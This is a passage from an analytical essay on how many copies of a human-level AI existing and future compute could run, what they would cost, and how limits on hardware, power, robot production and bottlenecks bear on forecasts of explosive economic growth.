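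One reply is that this takes time, because data centres have long-term contracts with other customers and employers need a while to decide what work to hand over. A government might also confine the system to secure hardware. These are good reasons to count only the developer's own chips for the first weeks or months, but weaker reasons to do so in the years after that, unless the restrictions last. The two counts differ greatly because most AI computing power is outside the top laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. However, OpenAI and Anthropic may absorb much more of it in the next few years.

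In *Compute as People*, Milkweed estimated that the world had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. He used the prices of AI services and chips to estimate that an H100 does as much in half an hour as an expert does in an hour, on tasks that models can already do. The whole stock could replace about 8 million workers on those tasks, compared with roughly a billion people in knowledge work. His estimate of two workers per chip is about three times the 0.6 in the corrected example, which is close for estimates this rough.

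Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a much larger estimate for chips shipped through 2027, which Jason Li published in October 2026. Li started from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, and concluded that it could support 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models. Memory is a sensible starting point because agents' long contexts can fill a chip's memory well before they use up its computing capacity. Epoch AI's newsletter noted that the upper part of Li's range exceeds the number of workers in the United States. With efficient open models, which anyone can download, the number could reach billions, though those agents would presumably be less capable.

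Byrnes expects human-level AI to use different methods from language models, so his own figure doesn't apply to them. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run such an AI at human speed, once researchers have spent a few years making the software efficient. He assumes this would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and estimates that a brain stores less than 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of learned information, which would fit in the card's memory. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per copy, the 4 million H100-equivalents of 2024 could have run 40 million copies. Nobody has written software that works this way, so companies couldn't run that many copies now, though they might be able to after a breakthrough.

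Some people argue that human-level AI would be safer if it arrived sooner, because the stock of chips grows every year, so a later system could immediately run as more copies and would be harder to govern. Byrnes replies that this argument is weak if a gaming PC can run human-level AI, since the overhang is already enormous. But if human-level AI has to be a very large language model, today's chips can run far fewer copies, and waiting would still increase how many could run at once.

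### What each copy costs

A developer with enough chips for a million copies might still lose money on most of them. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak objected to the idea that people can clone AI as often as they like. The large models of the time needed dozens of chips just to store their parameters, and he expected future models to need more.

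This sets the smallest installation that can run the model, but not the amount of hardware needed per copy, because many copies can share one stored set of parameters. In the example above, eight chips hold the parameters and run up to 1,300 copies with short contexts.

Barak's calculation of running costs is more of a problem for the large estimates. For a model with X trillion parameters, he worked as follows:

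1. An A100 rents for about $1 an hour, which in theory buys a million divided by X tokens.
2. Real systems do much worse, so he allowed 10,000 divided by X tokens per dollar.
3. A person speaks about 10,000 tokens an hour, which makes matching their speech cost $X an hour.
4. The model also has to generate thoughts it doesn't express, and to make several attempts so that it can choose the best. Barak multiplied by 10 to 100 for this.

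By this estimate, a model with X trillion parameters would cost $10X to $100X an hour to run. A model with 100 billion parameters would cost $1 to $10 an hour, which is less than most professionals earn, but one with 10 trillion would cost $100 to $1,000. Barak thought that reaching human-level AI by scaling alone would require at least 10 trillion parameters.

The second step is probably too pessimistic. Barak based it partly on how many times a second an A100 could run a small language model called BERT, but BERT processes a whole passage in each run, not a single token. The fourth step proved right, because reasoning models and agents now use far more tokens than they show to the user. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, each copy costs about $3 an hour in the corrected example, with 0.6 copies per chip, and one cent an hour in the uncorrected example, with 200 copies per chip.

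Toby Ord argues that reliance on inference could make the first human-level systems expensive to run. Developers can often improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer on each task. If the first system to match people does so only by using a thousand times as many tokens, the hardware that trained it can run only a thousandth as many copies. With contexts of 10,000 tokens, the example cluster would run 200 copies instead of 200,000. In that case, even the enormous amount of hardware used for training would not suddenly provide a large AI workforce.

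How long this lasts depends on how quickly the system becomes cheaper to run. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, the money that ran 200 copies would run 2,600 after one year and about 34,000 after two. Costs may fall more slowly on work that is harder to check than a benchmark. Still, if Ord is right, a large population of copies will most likely come a year or two after the first human-level system.

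Even after costs fall enough for an AI's owner to run a million copies that each match an ordinary expert, the owner could still use the same computing power to run far fewer copies that think longer and do better work.

### More copies or faster ones

An owner can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. When fewer copies share a group of chips, each step requires less arithmetic, so every copy gets its next token sooner. In the example with contexts of 1,000 tokens, eight chips run about 1,300 copies at 12 tokens a second each. If they ran only 100, each could write about 115 tokens a second, ignoring delays in communication between chips. With a thirteenth as many copies, each nearly ten times as fast, total output would fall by less than 30%.

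Running each copy even faster reduces total output, because the owner has to spread each step over more chips, which then spend more of their time exchanging data. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt estimated that k³ copies can be exchanged for one copy that is k² times as fast. With k = 5, 125 copies would be replaced by one that is 25 times as fast, which leaves a fifth of the total output. An owner would accept this loss only for work that can't be divided, such as a long proof in which each step depends on the last.

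Aschenbrenner used this rule to turn his 100 million automated researchers into about a million that work at roughly 100 times human speed. He seems to have counted speed twice. His 100 million are human-equivalents, calculated from total tokens, and he supposes that each copy already works at five times human speed, so there are only 20 million copies. Dividing by 125 leaves 160,000, which would still do as much thinking as 20 million people. He also expected better algorithms to make every copy 10 or 100 times faster without reducing the total amount of thinking, since Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was about ten times as fast as the original GPT-4 a year after GPT-4's release.

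Specialised hardware can run each copy faster. devrandom reports that a chip from the company Groq could run a single copy of a 70-billion-parameter model at 300 tokens a second, more than seven times the speed assumed in the post's main estimate.

### Copies and human-equivalents

A copy that runs without breaks works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs. If it also writes ten times as fast as a person thinks, it could do the work of 42 people, but only when it isn't waiting for a program to finish or a person to reply. That waiting may take up much of its time, and Amodei concedes that slow responses from the outside world could limit the AIs he describes.

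Speed also varies greatly with the task. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) found AI far faster than people at handling text, but not at operating a computer through its screen. The blog defines a digital employee as an agent that works 40 hours a week without waiting for a person's next instruction. It estimated in March 2026 that the world's computing power could support only 6.8 million such employees.

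Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated about 7 million digital workers in October 2025 for OpenAI alone. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models could process in a day by the number a human worker reads, thinks and writes in a day. The two estimates can differ so much because Epoch AI counted only tasks that AI could already do, so its digital workers didn't have to do a whole job. Epoch AI's summary of the same article gives "tens of millions", which suggests that the figure is very rough.

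Companies actually run far fewer agents. In 2026, roughly 30,000 ran at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, about a twentieth of the basic estimate for a cluster of 2,900 H100s. Anthropic has far more hardware than that, but it also needs chips for its customers, for training and for experiments. The 30,000 agents also aren't equivalent to 30,000 extra employees, because an agent waiting for an experiment to finish still counts as running, and a researcher may start ten agents on different ideas and use the work of only one.

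## How fast chips, data centres and power could be added

Once copies of an AI fill every chip available to its owner, running more of them takes more efficient software or more hardware. A software improvement can reach every chip within hours, but new hardware depends on a long chain of suppliers to design the chips, manufacture them, attach memory, and install them in a building with enough electricity to run them.

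### The present pace

At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that this stock tripled during 2025, so about 10 million of the 15 million were added that year.

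The amount of computing power added each year is also growing. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. If growth stays at 2.5-fold a year, companies will add 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and about 390 million in 2029, bringing the world's total to around 650 million. At 0.6 copies per chip, the figure in the corrected example, the world's chips could then run nearly 400 million copies, compared with 9 million at the start of 2026.

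The largest single sites are growing at a similar rate. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The record for power has doubled every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year, so computing capacity per watt has grown about 1.4-fold a year. The largest site is still Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which had a power capacity of about 946 megawatts in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

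Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a typical large AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing equipment. At that price, the whole $725 billion would buy about 16 gigawatts, though some of it goes on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

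### From chip design to packaging

A new AI chip usually takes two to three years to go from first plans to mass production. Engineers do most of the design work on computers, so AI labour could shorten this step most. A better design also gets more computing out of existing factories. But engineers still have to wait for test chips. A silicon wafer spends three months or more in the factory, and if the first version has a serious fault, they have to wait again.

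Building another chip factory takes longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, began constructing its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. It can build one in Taiwan in about two years. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and chipmakers order them a year or more ahead. A customer with enough money can move up the queue, but ASML can't make many more machines until its own suppliers expand. AI could help sooner by raising a factory's yield, the share of its chips that work. If the yield rose from 60% to 90%, the same factory would produce 50% more working chips.

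SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all high-bandwidth memory. A new memory factory takes two to three years to build. The companies can convert existing production lines faster, but then they make less memory for phones and ordinary computers. Memory was already short in 2026, and the shortage could last through 2030. Until new factories open, memory will mostly go to the buyers who pay the most.

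Packaging, the last step in making the chip, joins the processor and its memory on a shared base. Manufacturers can add packaging lines in about a year, often in buildings they already own, so spending more relieves a packaging shortage faster than the others.

### Buildings and electricity

The shell of an American data centre usually takes 18 to 24 months to build (Lovely, *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, 2026). *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (GlobeSt, 2026), citing Epoch AI's data, reports that sites of a gigawatt or more take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. To build faster, a company can pay for more construction crews or accept a cruder building, such as the large tents where Meta has put chips at its Prometheus site in Ohio.

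Electricity takes longer. The average wait for power in the United States is four years, Lovely writes, citing the property company JLL. Some gigawatt sites start up much sooner because their developers choose places with spare power or generate their own. Epoch AI also measures build times from the start of construction, and a developer may have applied for a grid connection well before then.

Generating power on site avoids the wait for the grid, but only for companies that can get the equipment. The backlog for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. One developer can outbid another for a turbine, but total power won't increase until manufacturers build more. On the grid, a solar, wind or battery project typically takes about five years, including permits and grid-impact studies, and a transmission line takes about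 ten. The utility AEP Ohio received so many requests that it had to pause new data-centre connections. AI could do the engineering studies much faster, but it could do less to speed up public hearings or resolve landowners' objections to power lines.

Companies carry out many of these steps at the same time, so the slowest one determines when new capacity comes online. A company that ordered everything in January 2027 could have the packaging lines in 2028, the building by the end of that year, output from a new chip factory in 2029 or 2030, and a grid connection, after an average wait, in 2031. Even if AI designed the chips in two months, the data centre would still open in 2031. A sudden increase in AI labour would therefore do little for the supply of hardware in its first year or two, beyond improving chip designs and yields.

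### If growth slows around 2030

Training runs can't keep growing at their present rate for long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the largest runs can grow about 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as the supply of power. At the paper's growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, they would reach those limits in about six years, in early 2031. Money could run short at about the same time. If the four largest spenders increased their investment by 77% every year, they would spend about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of current annual US GDP. They could afford that only if AI were already earning enormous revenues.

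If human-level AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, the delay caused by a slowdown at that point depends on how far away it still is in effective compute. The table uses the formula from the brain-based forecasts. In the slower cases, computing power either grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.5-fold a year, or doesn't grow at all.

| Growth after 2030 | Effective compute per year | Wait if 10 times more is needed | Wait if 1,000 times more is needed |
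|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power 5×, software 3× | 15× | 10 months | 2.6 years |
| Computing power 1.5×, software 3× | 4.5× | 18 months | 4.6 years |
| Computing power 1.5×, software 1.5× | 2.25× | 2.8 years | 8.5 years |
| Computing power flat, software 1.5× | 1.5× | 5.7 years | 17 years |

Unless AI does much of the research, the third row is more realistic than the second, because a shortage of chips for experiments would also slow software progress.

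A slowdown also lowers the chance that human-level AI arrives in any given year. If a forecaster thinks each tenfold increase in effective compute has a 15% chance of being enough, the yearly chance is about 17% at the present rate and less than 6% at the rate in the third row. So if AI hasn't reached human level by the early 2030s, forecasters should expect a much longer wait than if today's trends continued.

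### Two scenarios for the decade after parity

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider what happens if human-level AI arrives. They measure "AI research effort" as the number of human researchers, working remotely, it would take to match the contribution of all AI systems. They start from parity, when AI contributes as much as all of the roughly ten million human researchers. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year.

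In the conservative scenario, power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing by the time AI reaches parity, and AI research doesn't set off a feedback loop in software. In the aggressive scenario, parity comes soon, training runs can still grow, and the feedback loop occurs. The first three rows show annual growth, and the remaining rows follow from them.

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
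|---|---|---|
| Hardware for running AI | 2× a year | 2.5× a year |
| Training compute | No growth | 2× a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5× a year | 5× a year |
| AI research effort | 5× a year | 25× a year |
| Effort after one year, in human researchers | 50 million | 250 million |
| After two years | 250 million | 6.25 billion |
| After three years | 1.25 billion | 156 billion |

In the conservative case, three years of new hardware contribute a factor of 8 and better algorithms a factor of 15.6, which multiply to 125. In the aggressive case, the hardware for running AI contributes 15.6, larger training runs 8 and better algorithms 125, for a total of 15,625. If companies couldn't add a single chip after parity, the conservative case would still give a 15.6-fold increase in three years. (The paper says at one point that the conservative case gives a ten-billionfold increase over the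 decade, but its annual rates multiply to about ten million.)

Training compute appears in the calculation because a developer can use a larger training run to produce a smaller model that is as good as the old one and cheaper to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse count each doubling of effective training compute as a doubling of the number of AI researchers. But a calculation in their footnotes implies that halving the cost of running a model takes four times as much effective training compute. On that basis, research effort grows only about 3.2-fold a year in the conservative case and 7.9-fold in the aggressive one, and growth over three years falls to about 32-fold and 490-fold. They have some evidence for the higher rates, since the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance fell 500-fold in less than three years. They also note that developers could use the extra training to make the AI researchers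 more capable, which may be worth more than having more of them.

The conservative scenario is not very cautious about hardware. If computing power doubles every year and computing per watt rises 1.4-fold a year, AI's electricity use grows about 1.4-fold a year, or roughly thirtyfold in a decade. On present trends, AI will need about 100 gigawatts by the end of 2029. Thirty times that is 3,000 gigawatts, close to the 3,500 or so that the whole world now generates on average. Growth at this rate is more plausible for the first three years, when AI's use would rise from 100 gigawatts to nearly 300. Sustaining that growth for ten years would need either much more efficient chips or an industry that can build power stations far faster than today's can.

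### Factories that build factories

Industry might be able to expand without more human workers if AI could run robots. Today, a company that builds a second factory has to find workers for it, and factories can't produce workers. If robots could do the work, factories could produce the robots, machines and power stations for more factories, and each round of construction would increase the capacity for the next.

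Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast industry could grow with robots and chips in place of human workers (*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). He starts from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others, and companion tables that list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. He treats the robots and chips as two more products that the economy has to make. Then he uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest while each still supplies everything the others need.

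In a simplified example, an automated sector has $100 billion worth of factories, robots and power stations. After paying for materials and replacing whatever has worn out, it produces $80 billion worth of goods a year. If all of these goods are new factories, robots and power stations, the sector grows by 80% a year and doubles in 14 months. If half are houses and food for people, it grows by 40% a year and doubles in about 25 months.

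With the real tables, Binder gets a doubling time of about a year, or somewhat under two years when he allows for construction delays. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of total output. He assumes no new technology after human-level AI and uses 2017 production methods, which companies designed around human workers. The estimate is for physical output rather than GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse.

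The first doubling would take longer because there are almost no suitable robots yet and the machines for making them are scarce. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Robots would therefore do little to help companies get more power for AI in the first few years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach similar rates with much simpler calculations. If an automated factory can build another in two years, and three quarters of factories do so, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. They also calculate that a $100,000 robot working around the clock could replace about five shifts at $50,000 a year each and, after $25,000 in running costs, pay for itself in a little over five months. Binder calculates a payback time of six weeks for a $30,000 robot that replaces work costing $30 an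 hour, day and night. These payback times are weak evidence about growth, because they are based on today's wages, which would fall as robots became common, and because the profits can't buy more robots until a factory has built them.

### How many robots today's industry could make

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from existing factories and suppliers. It estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer went into humanoids, current supply would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year.

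Then they suppose robots suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost doesn't matter, and two years or more in most Western countries. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making 10 million would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. History suggests a determined government can speed up production greatly, but even in the Second World War the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

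Ten million robots running nonstop would work as many hours as 42 million people with 40-hour weeks, a little over 1% of the world's workforce. Binder's model is faster, with tens of millions of robots within a few years. Denain and Rivière assume that people manage and staff the factories, and they mostly leave out robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production. The two estimates are therefore compatible if growth follows Denain and Rivière's estimate in the early years and Binder's later.

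### Physical limits and doubts

Solar power could expand a long way before it ran short of sunlight. People use energy at about 0.01% of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, so energy use could grow 100-fold and still equal only 1% of that sunlight. They estimate that the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans would supply that much energy. Ordinary solar panels convert only about a fifth of the light into electricity, so they would have to cover several times that area. If energy use doubled every year, it would grow 100-fold in less than seven years. After about 13 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the planet, so growth at that pace couldn't last much longer than a decade on Earth.

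Materials could run short earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on this scale would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the 6.6 billion in known and estimated deposits. They expect miners to turn to poorer ores and engineers to find substitutes. Binder adds that mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become far more expensive without slowing growth much. He thinks oil is the only resource that would run out, and that an economy powered by solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years to double.

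The most doubtful assumption is that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. Binder argues that it could, because some of those jobs already require spatial reasoning and fast reactions, and people have used remote-controlled arms for skilled work since the 1940s. Brooks's evidence that robots still can't cope with an ordinary home doesn't refute this, because no AI can yet do every remote job either. But if physical skill takes ten years longer than intellectual skill, the industrial expansion will start ten years after human-level AI.

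Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that people can retrain for the remaining task as fast as the factories multiply. Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth but doubts that it could stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than the rest.

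Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. Someone who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows such an explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. That seems right, because input-output tables can show that an economy has the materials and equipment to double in a year, but not whether voters, planning authorities and landowners would let it.

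Past changes in economic growth give weak support for a fast transition. Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* says that each change to a faster kind of growth took less time than the economy took to double in the era before. If the next change followed this pattern, it would take less than 15 years, the economy's current doubling time, but the pattern is based on very few cases.

### Forecasts of the number of digital minds

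In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with expertise in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related subjects about how quickly a large population of digital minds could build up. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, which a human-level AI might or might not be. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that somebody would create one by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050.

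Caviola and Saad then asked how long after the first digital mind it would take for digital minds to collectively match the welfare capacity of a given number of people. They defined welfare capacity as the capacity to be benefited or harmed in a way that matters morally. Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040.

| Equivalent number of people | Median answer | Average answer, leaving out "never" |
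|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

The medians imply thousandfold growth in the second year, about tenfold a year for the next three years, and fourfold a year after that. The early growth is possible only with a compute overhang. The fourfold rate is close to the conservative scenario's fivefold. The averages are much higher because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries or longer.

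One respondent assumed that a digital mind would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the top speed of an H100. The world's chips at the start of 2026 could then have run about 15 million such minds, and a trillion would need 67,000 times as much computing power. Reaching that would take 12 years if hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, or between five and six if software also becomes three times as efficient every year. The hardware for the median answers could therefore exist if growth continues at its present rate, whether or not anyone would want a trillion digital minds. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already considered the subject important.

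*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), by Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates how many AI systems could have enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn, and flexible intelligence. Systems don't need subjective experience to be counted. Shiller makes the estimate in two ways, from the possible demand for such systems for each purpose and from how many the world's chips could run. He concludes that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but his 95% range covers several powers of ten.

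Shiller expects demand to limit the number of digital minds more than computing power does. In his median case, most digital minds are virtual friends, assistants and game characters, whose numbers depend on how many people want them. AI workers and participants in simulations could be far more numerous, but only in less likely scenarios. His figures don't directly show how many copies would run at once. He assumes a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, so a billion of them would need only about 36 million copies running at any moment.

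## Whether more copies would mean more results

A million copies of an AI that matches a professional won't necessarily achieve a million times as much as one professional. They might if the job is answering a million customers' emails, because each email is separate. Developing a drug is different, because chemists have to make the compound before anyone can test it, and adding copies doesn't make patients in a trial recover any faster.

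### Limits on parallel work

Suppose copies can take over 80% of a project, measured by the time people spend on it, and the remaining 20% keeps its old pace. If the copies finish their part instantly, the project still takes a fifth of the original time, so it runs at most five times faster. More generally, if copies do a share a of the work n times as fast, the whole project runs

1 / (1 − a + a/n)

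times as fast. With a = 0.8, copies that work ten times as fast speed up the project 3.6-fold, and copies that work a million times as fast speed it up 5-fold. Raising a to 99% would make the limit 100-fold. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much faster a program will run on more processors.

Much of the remaining time is often spent waiting. More copies couldn't shorten a drug trial that follows patients for two years, and the law can add further delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Pfizer's Covid vaccine. American regulators held a key meeting on it almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than particle physics or drug development.

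Copies can also duplicate each other's work. If 1,000 copies each pick one of 1,000 research ideas at random, they will test only about 632 of them. Identical copies with identical instructions could do far worse, because they would tend to pick the same idea. A coordinator can assign different ideas, but can't always tell in advance which lines of work will overlap. Economists often allow for duplication by assuming that the speed of progress is proportional to research effort raised to some power below 1. If the power is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress only a thousand times as fast.

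Identical copies are also poor at checking each other. If five reviewers each miss a fifth of the faults, about one fault in 3,000 will get past all five when their errors are independent, but one in five will when the reviewers are copies that miss the same faults. A developer can reduce this problem by using different models as reviewers, or by running tests that don't depend on any model's judgement.

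### Weak links

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. A weak link is a task that output depends on and that more of other tasks can't replace. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine the output of all tasks, Yᵢ, into total output Y with this formula:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which economists also use to measure how well researchers can replace chips. Jones and Tonetti assume it is well below 1. Under that assumption, if every task except one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

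History gives this view some support. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth didn't speed up. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes these examples from an article by Charles Jones. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%.

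A figure this low requires a very low elasticity and no useful new work for the people AI replaces. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) derive how much output rises when people still do a fraction f of all tasks and AI makes the rest almost free. If people stay in their old tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity. If everyone AI replaces can move to the remaining tasks, it rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

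| Share of tasks left to people | σ | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.19× | 2.4× |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2× | 4× |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.8× | 18× |
| 10% | 0.5 | 10× | 100× |

Jones's 19% matches the top row if nobody changes occupation. In practice some people would, though an accountant can't quickly become a surgeon or an electrician.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation could speed up growth. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 wouldn't have happened. Better machines helped mainly because companies used them for more and more tasks. If AI continues this pattern, growth in the model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once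 AI takes over the last weak links. The results are preliminary and depend on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks businesses automated each year.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The blogger expects automation to happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), another recent model, by Davidson and colleagues, allows growth to explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Jones accepts that growth can speed up once the vast majority of weak links are gone. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he gives the example that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. AI that met the strictest definitions of human-level would take over nearly all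 the tasks that still need people at once, so weak links are a better reason to expect slow growth before human-level AI than after it.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes what might happen if people could copy whole workers. An em is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, made from a scan of it. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a thousand or fewer exceptionally productive people. Because anyone can make another copy of a willing worker, competition pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. A busy em can split off a copy for an afternoon's task, and the copy needs no briefing because it shares the original's memories.

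Hanson expects the em economy to double about every month, mainly because factories could produce new workers as well as new machines. The monthly figure also fits the pattern Hanson sees in past jumps in growth, but it is about twelve times faster than the rate Damon Binder calculated from American industry's actual inputs. In Hanson's 2001 model, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarize, growth rises from 4.3% to about 40% a year, so the economy doubles roughly every two years.

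Speed would also make the limits on parallel work more obvious. Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a person, so an hour's wait for a delivery would feel to it like six weeks. Nobody yet knows how to make an em, but each one would start with a whole person's skills and judgement, unlike a language model, and could take over an entire job immediately.

### The case for explosive growth

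Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output rises at least 30% above its previous peak. They give three reasons why AI that can replace workers might cause it.

The main argument is that AI lets companies double labour as well as machines, which should roughly double output. Some of the new workers also do research, which improves technology, so output more than doubles and growth speeds up. The argument holds even if doubling labour and machines somewhat less than doubles output. Given existing estimates of how quickly ideas become harder to find, the exponent linking output to these inputs has to be above 0.68, where 1 means that doubling the inputs doubles output.

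Economic growth could also become explosive without any new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the hardware to match one worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, assuming a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that price, an economy that invests 20% of its output would grow by more than 30% a year. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. The estimate leaves out robots. It also leaves out wear on equipment, which could double the investment needed.

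A single large rise in output would be explosive growth if it happened quickly. With 10% of tasks left to people and an elasticity of 0.5, output could rise 100-fold. At 30% growth a year, that would take less than 18 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Their reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
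|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains give countries strong reasons to allow it, and England couldn't stop the spread of its industrial machines | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or equipment runs short | Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and built-up land nearly 100-fold | Unlikely |
| Automation is slow | It should take 40 years at most, and the last tasks add the most output | Unlikely |
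| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | People would have to keep a large share of tasks, perhaps a quarter | Unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | Past GDP estimates have not been consistently too low | Unlikely |
| Research gets harder | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| Customers prefer human workers | This probably applies to only 5% to 10% of tasks | Very unlikely |
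| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | None of them let companies manufacture labour | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets limits | The economy is still far below them | Very unlikely |

Even if each objection is unlikely to be decisive, the chance that at least one is can be substantial. If five objections each had a 10% chance of being decisive and four each had a 3% chance, and they were independent, the chance that none was decisive would be 52%. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate about a 50% chance of explosive growth this century if AI can do nearly all tasks, though they expect the obstacles to be correlated. They think any estimate below 20% is unreasonably low.

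Their reply about regulation is the least convincing. England's bans on exporting machines failed because people could smuggle machines and blueprints into countries that wanted them, but a government that wants to protect its own doctors or lawyers only has to refuse to license AI.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing useful applications and adopting those applications. Inventors may work very quickly, but organisations adopt a technology only as fast as they can change their procedures, staff and rules. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around electric motors. Adoption is even slower where errors can kill people,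 because developers have to prove that a system is safe in real use.

Boaz Barak gives some older examples. A university team's driverless car won a race through mock city streets in 2007, but driverless cars were still rare 15 years later. NASA employed people to do calculations by hand until the 1960s, about thirty years after the cost of machine calculation began to fall rapidly.

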